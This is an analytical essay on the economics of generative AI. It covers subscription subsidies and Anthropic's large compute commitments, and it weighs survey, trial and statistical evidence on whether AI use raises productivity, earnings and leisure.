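Armstrong reports that people on Claude's Enterprise plan who don't use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spend less than $75 a month, while the top 5% of users, who do use it, spend about $1,500. Anthropic sells individuals a Max plan for $200 a month. If a Max subscriber used $1,500 worth of tokens a month at list prices, and each dollar's worth cost Anthropic 30 cents to supply, an invented figure, serving that person would cost $450 a month. Over a year, Anthropic would receive $2,400 from the subscriber and spend $5,400, for a loss of $3,000.

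Light users can help pay for heavy ones, as gym members who rarely go help pay for those who train every day, but not always in full. Suppose 100 people each pay $100 a month, and that serving them costs $30 a month for each of 90 light users and $900 for each of 10 heavy users. The company takes in $10,000 a month and spends $11,700, so it loses $1,700.

| | Revenue | Cost of light users | Cost of heavy users | Result |
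|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | $10,000 | $2,700 | $9,000 | −$1,700 |
| After costs per unit fall 40% | $10,000 | $1,620 | $5,400 | +$2,980 |
| After heavy users also double their use | $10,000 | $1,620 | $10,800 | −$2,420 |

Cheaper computing can make a loss-making subscription plan profitable without any change in prices or customers. This is the main reason to think subsidised growth can be worth paying for. But coding agents can use up whatever allowance their users have, and if heavy users double their consumption, the plan can lose more than before.

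AI companies can control the cost of heavy use with usage limits. Anthropic's plans have allowances and charge for use beyond them, and its self-service Enterprise plan charges a monthly fee per person plus standard rates for tokens. This protects the margin but removes part of what attracted heavy users, some of whom may leave for a supplier that still subsidizes their use.

Such subsidies can't explain most of Anthropic's growth, because subscriptions supplied only 21% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Its third-quarter sales were also 1.72 times its total spending on computing, including research, so overall it was not selling its services for less than the computing they used. Individual subscribers could still be very unprofitable.

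OpenAI's finances are less clear. Its costs are about twice its sales, and it serves hundreds of millions of people who pay nothing. Outsiders don't know how much of the cost is research, so they can't tell whether paying customers cover the cost of their own use.

### $895 billion of promises

Anthropic has committed about $895.4 billion to purchases and leases, almost all for computing and infrastructure. Leases with Google and the chip designer Broadcom make up nearly a third of this, and deals with Amazon, Oracle and SpaceX are worth more than $100 billion each, according to *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026).

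The payments run until 2045, with about $447.5 billion due before 2031. About $69.8 billion of that is due in the year to September 2027. The remaining $377.7 billion is due over the following 39 months, an average of $116 billion a year.

Anthropic must pay much of this even if its customers buy little. It told investors that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet the commitments. The long contracts do cost less than the short-term capacity that pushed the company into a loss in the third quarter. But Anthropic normally books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it risks either ordering too little and overpaying for more later, or paying for computing it doesn't need.

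In the third quarter, Anthropic's costs other than computing, share-based pay and donations were about 27% of revenue. If that share stays the same and the commitments cover all its computing, its yearly cash result is roughly

0.73 × revenue − committed payments

Suppose sales stay at October's pace of $81 billion a year through September 2027, then grow 10% a year. Such a pause is possible. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*, estimated that sales barely grew between July and September, although they rose again in October. The table is in billions of dollars and spreads the payments after the first year evenly.

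| Year to September | Revenue | Committed payments | Other costs | Result | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 81 | 70 | 22 | −11 | −11 |
| 2028 | 89 | 116 | 24 | −51 | −62 |
| 2029 | 98 | 116 | 26 | −44 | −106 |
| 2030 | 108 | 116 | 29 | −37 | −143 |

Anthropic could survive this. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised $81.3 billion in its IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). If all the proceeds went to the company, it would still have about $70 billion in September 2030. But it would have spent most of its investors' money on capacity that its customers didn't fully pay for, and it would probably struggle to raise more.

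If the five biggest customers left at the start and took 21% of sales with them, first-year revenue would be $64 billion and the loss would double to $23 billion. Falling prices would have a similar effect, because the committed payments would stay the same. Anthropic could cut research or rent out spare capacity, but renting it out would be harder if demand for AI had slowed generally, because other companies would have spare capacity too.

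To cover $116 billion of payments a year, Anthropic would need annual sales of about $159 billion, nearly twice October's pace. At 5% monthly growth, its run rate would reach that level around the end of 2027.

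## Whether use produces value

The main reason to treat AI companies' revenue as evidence of value is that people who buy a service normally expect it to be worth at least its price. Economists call this reasoning revealed preference. The evidence is stronger when buyers come back, because by then they know the product. Most of Anthropic's growth in the year to September 2026 came from existing customers. But buyers can misjudge a product, and a purchase can benefit the buyer without benefiting anyone else.

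### What a purchase reveals

If a company spends $50,000 to test AI for six months, its supplier books the same revenue whether the test succeeds or fails. An employer may also be unable to judge whether AI is helping. A manager who buys 1,000 licences can see how often employees log in, but not whether their reports improved or how long the work would have taken without AI.

Buying something to avoid falling behind competitors can make sense for each buyer but leave the buyers worse off as a group. Suppose two law firms compete for a contract that would bring $1 million in profit, and each has an even chance of winning. If only one uses AI to prepare its bid, its chance rises to 60%. Using AI is then worth $100,000 to either firm, whatever the other does, so both pay $50,000 for it. Their chances are even again, but the AI company has earned $100,000 and the two firms together are $100,000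 worse off. The client may receive better bids, but the AI company's revenue doesn't measure that benefit.

Revenue can also understate value, because it leaves out consumer surplus and most people who use chatbots pay nothing.

### A price for free use

In 2025, the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that Americans had gained $97 billion in consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). The four main suppliers had earned about $7 billion from generative AI in the United States. Collis explained in a talk that they multiplied 82.3 million users by $98 a month and by 12 months.

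The $98 came from a choice experiment in *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for money. Each person was offered one randomly chosen amount between $1 and $500. The share who refused each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under that curve is the average value of a month's access.

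In March 2026, the average value per user was $124.50 a month. Across 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year, compared with $116 billion in July 2025. The July 2025 estimate used the same $98 average as the 2024 estimate, so the rise from $97 billion to $116 billion came entirely from growth in the number of users. By July 2026 the total had reached $183 billion, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, although the average value per user had slipped since March.

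Most users value AI at much less than the average. In March, half would have given it up for a month for about $11, less than the price of a standard subscription. A small group with very high valuations raises the average, so the total depends heavily on how the researchers treat that group.

They fitted a curve of the form

share who keep access when offered p dollars = 1 / (1 + (p / m)^b)

Here m is the median valuation, $11.48, and b controls how quickly people accept as the offer rises. The reported average implies that b is about 0.41. When b is below 1, the area under the curve is infinite, so the average is finite only because the researchers stopped counting at $500. The table shows how the average changes with that limit.

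| Highest valuation counted | Average value a month | US total a year |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | about $65 | about $89 billion |
| $500, as in the paper | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | about $200 | about $280 billion |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the $500 limit conservative because 12% of people refused even that much. But the fitted curve implies that about 18% would refuse $500, more than actually did, so the estimate may be too high even below the limit.

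Nobody in the survey had to give anything up, so respondents lost nothing by giving a high answer. Brynjolfsson (2025) describes earlier experiments on other digital products in which participants risked losing access. A similar experiment with AI would provide stronger evidence. The 2026 paper also compares its $172 billion with about $14 billion of worldwide consumer revenue, but nearly half of the respondents used AI for work, so some of the value they reported may come from tools their employers pay for.

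Even an honest answer about what a product is worth to someone can overstate its benefit to society. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues found in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023) that students wanted about $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while others stayed. On average, they would also have paid $28 for everyone at their university to leave. A student who uses a chatbot mainly to keep up with classmates may be in the same position.

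### Hours saved at work

*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, uses a survey in which American workers who had used AI in the previous week estimated how many more hours they would have needed without it. With non-users counted as saving no time, the estimated savings were 1.6% of all working hours in the first quarter of 2025 and 2.2% a year later. In late 2024, users had reported saving 5.4% of their own hours, and the St. Louis Fed estimated from this that productivity across the whole workforce had risen by 1.1%.

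AI assisted 6.3% of working hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4.1% in late 2024, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. Workers reported saving about 21 minutes per hour of AI use. That figure was slightly higher at the start of the series, so nearly all the growth in time savings came from more use rather than larger savings per hour. Bick and colleagues also found that people who used AI at work spent about as many hours a week on it in May 2026 as in late 2024. This is surprising given how much the models improved, and may mean that people misjudge how much time they save.

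Bick and colleagues give a formula for the effect on the whole economy:

productivity gain = the sum, over all tasks, of (task's share of work × share of workers using AI for it × gain when they use it)

If a task makes up 5% of all work, 60% of the people who do it use AI, and AI makes them 30% more productive, the economy gains 0.9%. Few tasks have a rate of use that high. In the survey, the highest was 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information, and no one reported using AI for driving trucks or collecting specimens from patients. AI can therefore produce a large gain in a trial but a small one across the economy.

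### What trials and company data have found

Experiments measure the last term in the formula without relying on workers' own estimates. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer service agents as their employer introduced a tool that suggested replies. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues) combined results from randomised trials of 4,867 programmers at three companies. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) randomly gave some of 7,137 office workers an AI assistant built into their email and writing software. *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) ran trials on an online shopping platform. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on software they knew well, and chose at random which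 tasks they could use AI for.

| Setting | Tool and period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Assistant based on GPT-3, 2020–21 | 15% more problems solved an hour |
| Programmers at three companies | GitHub Copilot, 2022–23 | 26% more tasks completed |
| Office workers at 66 firms | Microsoft Copilot with GPT-4, 2023–24 | Two hours less email a week, no detectable change in the amount or mix of tasks |
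| Online shopping platform | Language models of 2023–24 | Sales up 0–16%, depending on the use |
| METR's experienced programmers | Mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, early 2025 | Tasks took 19% longer |
| Some of the same programmers | Coding agents, late 2025 | Tasks took 18% less time (range: 38% less to 9% more) |

METR's first trial shows that self-reported time savings can be wrong. The programmers believed afterward that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them slower. In the later trial, many programmers withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so METR thought the result probably understated the benefit. Their reluctance also suggests that they valued AI, although they may have valued it because it made work more pleasant rather than faster.

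The customer service study offers some evidence that the gains last. According to NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI*, when the tool broke down, agents who had been using it still did better than those who never had, which suggests they had learned from it. By contrast, in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, by Anthropic researchers Shen and Tamkin (2026), programmers who learned a new software library with an AI assistant scored about 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those who learned without one. The customer service tool passed on the methods of the company's best agents, while the programmers could let the assistant do the work.

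Studies of coding agents also disagree about lasting gains. *AI Agents, Productivity, and Higher-Order Thinking* (Sarkar, 2025) found that organisations accepted 39% more code changes per week after Cursor made its agent the default. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) found that open-source projects' output jumped after they adopted Cursor, but the increase faded within about two months, while the code stayed more complex and produced more automated warnings. More code can bring later maintenance work that a count of changes leaves out.

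Across whole firms, the measured effects are smaller. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI Adoption, Productivity and Employment* that adopting AI raised labour productivity at European firms by about 4%, though their survey also covered older kinds of AI. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than 80% of firms reported that AI had no effect on their employment or productivity over the previous three years. Executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

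None of these studies tested models released in 2026, which can do longer tasks with less supervision. The studies' estimates probably understate how much the technology can now help with a well-chosen task, but the reasons individual gains did not show up in company results may still apply.

### Earnings and hours in Denmark

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) is the largest study of chatbot use and workers' pay. With Statistics Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, including software development, teaching and customer support. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered in late 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard then linked the answers to official records of pay and hours.

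Humlum and Vestergaard compared how earnings changed for chatbot users and non-users after ChatGPT's release. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any fixed gap between the groups. If users earned 10% more than non-users in both 2022 and 2024, the estimated effect is zero. The method relies on the assumption that the two groups' pay would have grown at the same rate without chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard checked this against earlier trends.

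The estimated effects of chatbots on earnings and hours were close to zero, even for people who used them daily or reported large benefits. The updated results rule out average effects above 2%. FlowingData (2025) reported a limit of 1% for an earlier version, so the update is slightly less precise. The update's records still end in December 2024.

A productivity gain could easily raise pay by too little for the study to detect. The earlier version estimated that users saved about 3% of their time on average. If employers passed on, hypothetically, a fifth of that, pay would rise by only 0.6%. The study is therefore good evidence against large early effects on pay, but weak evidence against modest productivity gains.

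Chatbot users who changed occupation tended to move into better-paid work, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. There were too few of them to change the average. Ambitious workers may also be more likely both to try chatbots and to change jobs, which could explain some of the difference.

Young workers may be an exception to the finding that AI has not affected employment. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) found that US employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. If employers were replacing these workers with AI, that would suggest AI could do work that employers used to pay people to do. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not cut young workers' jobs more than other workplaces. A review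 for Brookings found the research on AI's labour-market effects inconclusive.

### Where the saved time goes

In the Danish survey, 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other work tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. Some of those other tasks exist only because of AI. Teachers, including many who had never used a chatbot themselves, reported checking whether students had used AI for homework. Checking AI's output and making sure its use followed the rules made up 35% of the new AI-related tasks workers described.

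Saving time at one stage of the work also won't raise output if another stage limits how much gets finished. Suppose ten lawyers each draft ten contracts a week, at two hours a contract, and one partner spends 40 hours checking all 100. A chatbot halves the drafting time, which saves the lawyers 100 hours a week. The partner can still check only 100 contracts, so the firm finishes no more than before. If AI drafts take 10% longer to check, the firm finishes only about 91. All ten lawyers could truthfully report that AI saved them time, even though the firm produced less.

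The firm could train a second partner to check contracts, find other work for the lawyers, or employ fewer of them. Each option takes time and a decision by someone other than the lawyer using the chatbot. Dillon and colleagues' trial fits this explanation. Workers could reduce their email time on their own, but changing the mix of work requires colleagues' cooperation.

Workers who produce more with AI may not earn more. Salaries change slowly, and an employer has little reason to pay users more if anyone can learn to use the same tool. If competing law firms all become faster, clients may get most of the benefit through lower fees. A comparison of users with non-users would not show a benefit that reached both groups equally.

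### More leisure at home

Time saved outside work doesn't appear in salaries or company accounts. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) looked for it in the browsing records of more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. The households had agreed to let the research company Comscore record activity on their home computers. The economists used language models to classify websites as either leisure or productive, with productive sites including those for purposes such as education or job hunting.

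Comparing households that used ChatGPT with those that didn't could mislead. Someone who starts a course, for example, may begin using ChatGPT and spend less time on games because of the course. Blank and colleagues therefore used an instrument, something that affects whether people adopt ChatGPT but should have no other effect on their later leisure. Their instrument was the share of a household's browsing in 2021 that went to sites whose functions ChatGPT could later perform. A household that spent its time online looking up facts, for example, had more use for a chatbot than one that spent it watching videos.

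Blank and colleagues then compared households of similar age, income and region, using only the differences in ChatGPT adoption that the 2021 browsing predicted. ChatGPT multiplied time spent on leisure sites by about 4.5 (150 log points), while total time on productive sites, including ChatGPT itself, stayed about the same. People mostly opened ChatGPT around productive browsing. The researchers conclude that ChatGPT helped people finish more in the same time, and they use a model to estimate an efficiency gain of 76–176%.

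The size of the leisure effect is a reason for caution. A household one standard deviation higher on the instrument was only 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT. The instrumental estimate divides the difference in leisure browsing by this difference in adoption, which multiplies the leisure difference by about 40. A difference of less than 4% in leisure browsing between households one standard deviation apart could therefore produce the whole result.

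Such a small difference could have another cause. For example, a household with someone applying to college in 2021 would have spent unusually long on informational sites that year, then gone back to more videos and games whether or not it used ChatGPT. Blank and colleagues control for the broad mix of earlier browsing, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. Their records also leave out phones and everything people do offline, so some of the extra leisure may have moved from another screen. They observe how people spent their time but not what they achieved, so their estimate of the efficiency gain depends on their model of how households divide their time.

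If the result holds, it is a real benefit that would not be captured in GDP. When someone finishes a job application sooner and watches films in the time saved, measured output does not rise unless the household also spends more.

### American productivity in 2026

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. In the third quarter of 2026, it grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in American businesses outside farming, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026), published on December 8. The first estimate, reported a month earlier in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), was 3.6%. The long-run averages in the table are from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026).

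| Period | Growth at an annual rate |
|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2007 to last quarter of 2019 | 1.5% |
| Last quarter of 2019 to second quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 5.2% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4%, first estimate |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6%, revised to 4.9% |

Productivity growth varies too much from quarter to quarter for a single quarter to show a trend. Nonfarm business productivity grew 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. If that figure uses the first estimate for the latest quarter, the revision would raise it to about 2.4%. Either rate is close to the average since late 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release.

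Revisions to the data can be as large as the effect economists are looking for. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025 but left the output estimates unchanged, which raised measured productivity.

AI could plausibly account for part of the recent growth. In Bick and colleagues' survey, time savings rose from 1.6% to 2.2% of hours. If that increase had turned fully into output, it would have added about half a percentage point to productivity over a year, or a quarter of the 2.1% growth. But this assumes that workers' estimates are right and that no saved time is lost in the ways described above.

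Other explanations fit the same figures. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) lists better use of existing staff alongside AI as a possible cause, since companies have been raising output while hiring few people. Investment matters too. Economists divide the growth of output per hour into parts:

growth of output per hour = capital's share of income × growth of capital per hour + contribution of workers' skills + growth of total factor productivity

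Total factor productivity is output compared with labour and capital together. Building data centres adds to capital per hour worked, so the AI boom can raise labour productivity even if nobody has yet gained from using the models.

Total factor productivity, adjusted for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment, grew only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026). A broad gain from AI should eventually raise this measure. Fortune (2026) reported that the Kansas City Fed traced most of the recent improvement in productivity to a few industries and called it "not yet broad-based".

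Official statistics may also miss some gains. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, cites an argument by Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz that national accounts can overlook time savings and improvements in quality. For example, if a lawyer writes a clearer contract for the same fee, GDP may not change.

Executives mostly describe AI's productivity gains as still to come. St. Louis Fed economists studied transcripts of American companies' earnings calls from 2000 to 2025 and found that about 95% of the sentences linking AI to productivity were about the future, compared with about three quarters of other sentences about productivity. This could reflect early investment in a useful technology or optimism meant for shareholders.

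### Electric motors, computers and the J-curve

*The Dynamo and the Computer*, by the historian Paul David (1990), makes the best-known case that the benefits of a new technology can be delayed. Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors still supplied little factory power at the end of the century. Factories had been designed around a single steam engine, which turned long shafts and belts that drove every machine. Many owners at first replaced the engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts.

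The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build lighter single-storey factories, and stop one machine without stopping the others. This usually required a new building, and few owners wanted to scrap an old one that still made money. Productivity growth in American manufacturing accelerated sharply in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations opened. David attributed roughly half of that acceleration to electric motors.

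Computers followed a similar path. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American labour productivity grew about 1.5% a year from the early 1970s to the mid-1990s, then close to 3% a year for about a decade. The delay was partly because computers were only about 2% of American businesses' capital in the early 1990s, so even very useful ones could not have raised total output much. Similarly, people use AI for only 6% of working hours today, so even very useful AI could not raise total output much at that level of use.

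Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) offered a further explanation in *The Productivity J-Curve*. To benefit from a new technology, firms have to redesign work and train people. Statisticians count the hours that go into this, but mostly don't count the improved way of working as something the firm has produced. Measured productivity therefore falls below its true level at first and rises above it later, because firms are then benefiting from an asset that doesn't appear in the accounts.

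Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 a year. Ten of them spend two years redesigning its processes, after which everyone produces 15% more.

| Year | Employees producing | Employees redesigning | Output per employee if the redesign works | Output per employee if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
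| 4 | 100 | 0 | $115,000 | $100,000 |

Measured productivity rises 28% in year 4 if the redesign works, although the new process raised output by only 15%. It rises 11% even if the redesign fails, because ten people go back to their old jobs. A recovery after a dip therefore doesn't prove success. The test is whether productivity ends up higher than before the dip and higher than at similar firms that didn't adopt the technology.

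Some evidence suggests that AI follows such a curve. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that American manufacturers lost productivity soon after adopting AI, but that earlier adopters later did better. Their data end in 2021, so they cover tools such as machine vision rather than chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard think Danish workplaces may now be at the bottom of the curve, because employers have spent heavily on training and new tools without a measurable return.

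### Delay or disappointment

A technology that will raise productivity in ten years and one that never will can look the same today, with high adoption, spending by firms and little change in aggregate productivity. Historians chose electricity and computers as examples because those technologies eventually succeeded, the same bias that Rogers saw in research on diffusion. The J-curve doesn't specify when gains should appear, so another year of weak results can't refute it. Fortune cited an estimate that technologies normally take 20 to 30 years to spread across regions, occupations and firms.

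More detailed evidence could show sooner whether the gains from AI are delayed or just small. If they are delayed, firms that redesigned their work in 2023 should be pulling ahead of similar firms that started in 2025. If they are small, early adopters should show no lead after several years, and many should cut their spending once their trials end. Repeated renewals at prices that cover the full cost of supply would be better evidence of value than purchases alone, because subsidies and trial budgets couldn't explain them.

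Researchers could also count finished work, such as completed contracts or customer problems that stay solved, instead of hours saved. If AI use produces value, industries that use it heavily should show rising total factor productivity even when they aren't building data centres.

Most trials so far have given AI to individuals for a few months. In the law firm example, a trial like that would show faster drafting but not whether the firm would ever add a second partner to check the contracts. A stronger test would randomly assign AI to whole offices, with training and freedom to change how they work, and track their output for two or three years.
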